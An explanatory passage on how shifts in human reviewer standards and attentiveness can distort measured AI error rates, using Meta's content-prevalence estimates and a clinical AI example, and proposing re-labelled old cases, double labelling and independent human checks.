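Every method so far assumes the human label is correct. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected the labels on the sampled posts, so users may have seen no more of this content than before.

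In the same period, the estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Meta attributes the drop to adjustments in its detection technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the published percentages would be the same if the company had matched each explanation to the wrong change.

An always-valid test does not protect against changes in how reviewers judge decisions. Its guarantee covers only bad luck in the sampling, so if reviewers start to apply a stricter standard, the alarm will correctly signal a rise in the measured error rate even if the AI makes no more errors than before. More dangerously, reviewers may become less careful as errors increase. If the true error rate doubles from 1% to 2% while the share of errors that reviewers notice falls from 90% to 45%, the measured rate stays at 0.9%.

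The most direct safeguard is to have reviewers label a fixed set of old cases again, without telling them which cases are old. Suppose that Meta had kept the earlier sample of Instagram posts, with an estimate of 0.065%, and gave it to the newly trained reviewers:

| New estimate from the old sample | What explains the rise from 0.065% to 0.100% |
|---|---|
| 0.065% | Users really saw more nudity |
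| 0.080% | 0.015 points from the new standard, 0.020 from a real increase |
| 0.100% | The new standard alone |

Because violations are rare, a practical set would contain extra violations and borderline posts, and the operator would have to weight them as in any other sample.

Old cases have weaknesses too. Reviewers may remember them, and the set contains no examples of newer kinds of harm. Sometimes the rules have changed, so a different label is now correct. An operator can deal with much of this by replacing part of the set every few months and having reviewers label the old and new parts together at each change.

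Having two people label some cases independently shows how much disagreement is normal. In Nolla's first stage, two physicians separately judge each of the first 100 patients, but later stages require only one physician. If Nolla slipped some of the first 100 cases into the later physicians' work, it could tell whether a change in agreement came from the AI or from the physicians. Planted cases with a known error would instead measure the share of errors that physicians notice.

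Meta plans to use AI tools to help measure how often users see forbidden content, starting with its next reports. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but an update can change its standard overnight. If it resembles the system that moderates the posts, both may also miss the same violations. Meta could run the old and new methods on the same posts for a few months before switching. It would also need to keep some people labelling random posts without seeing the AI's verdict, since those labels are the only check on mistakes that both AI systems make.
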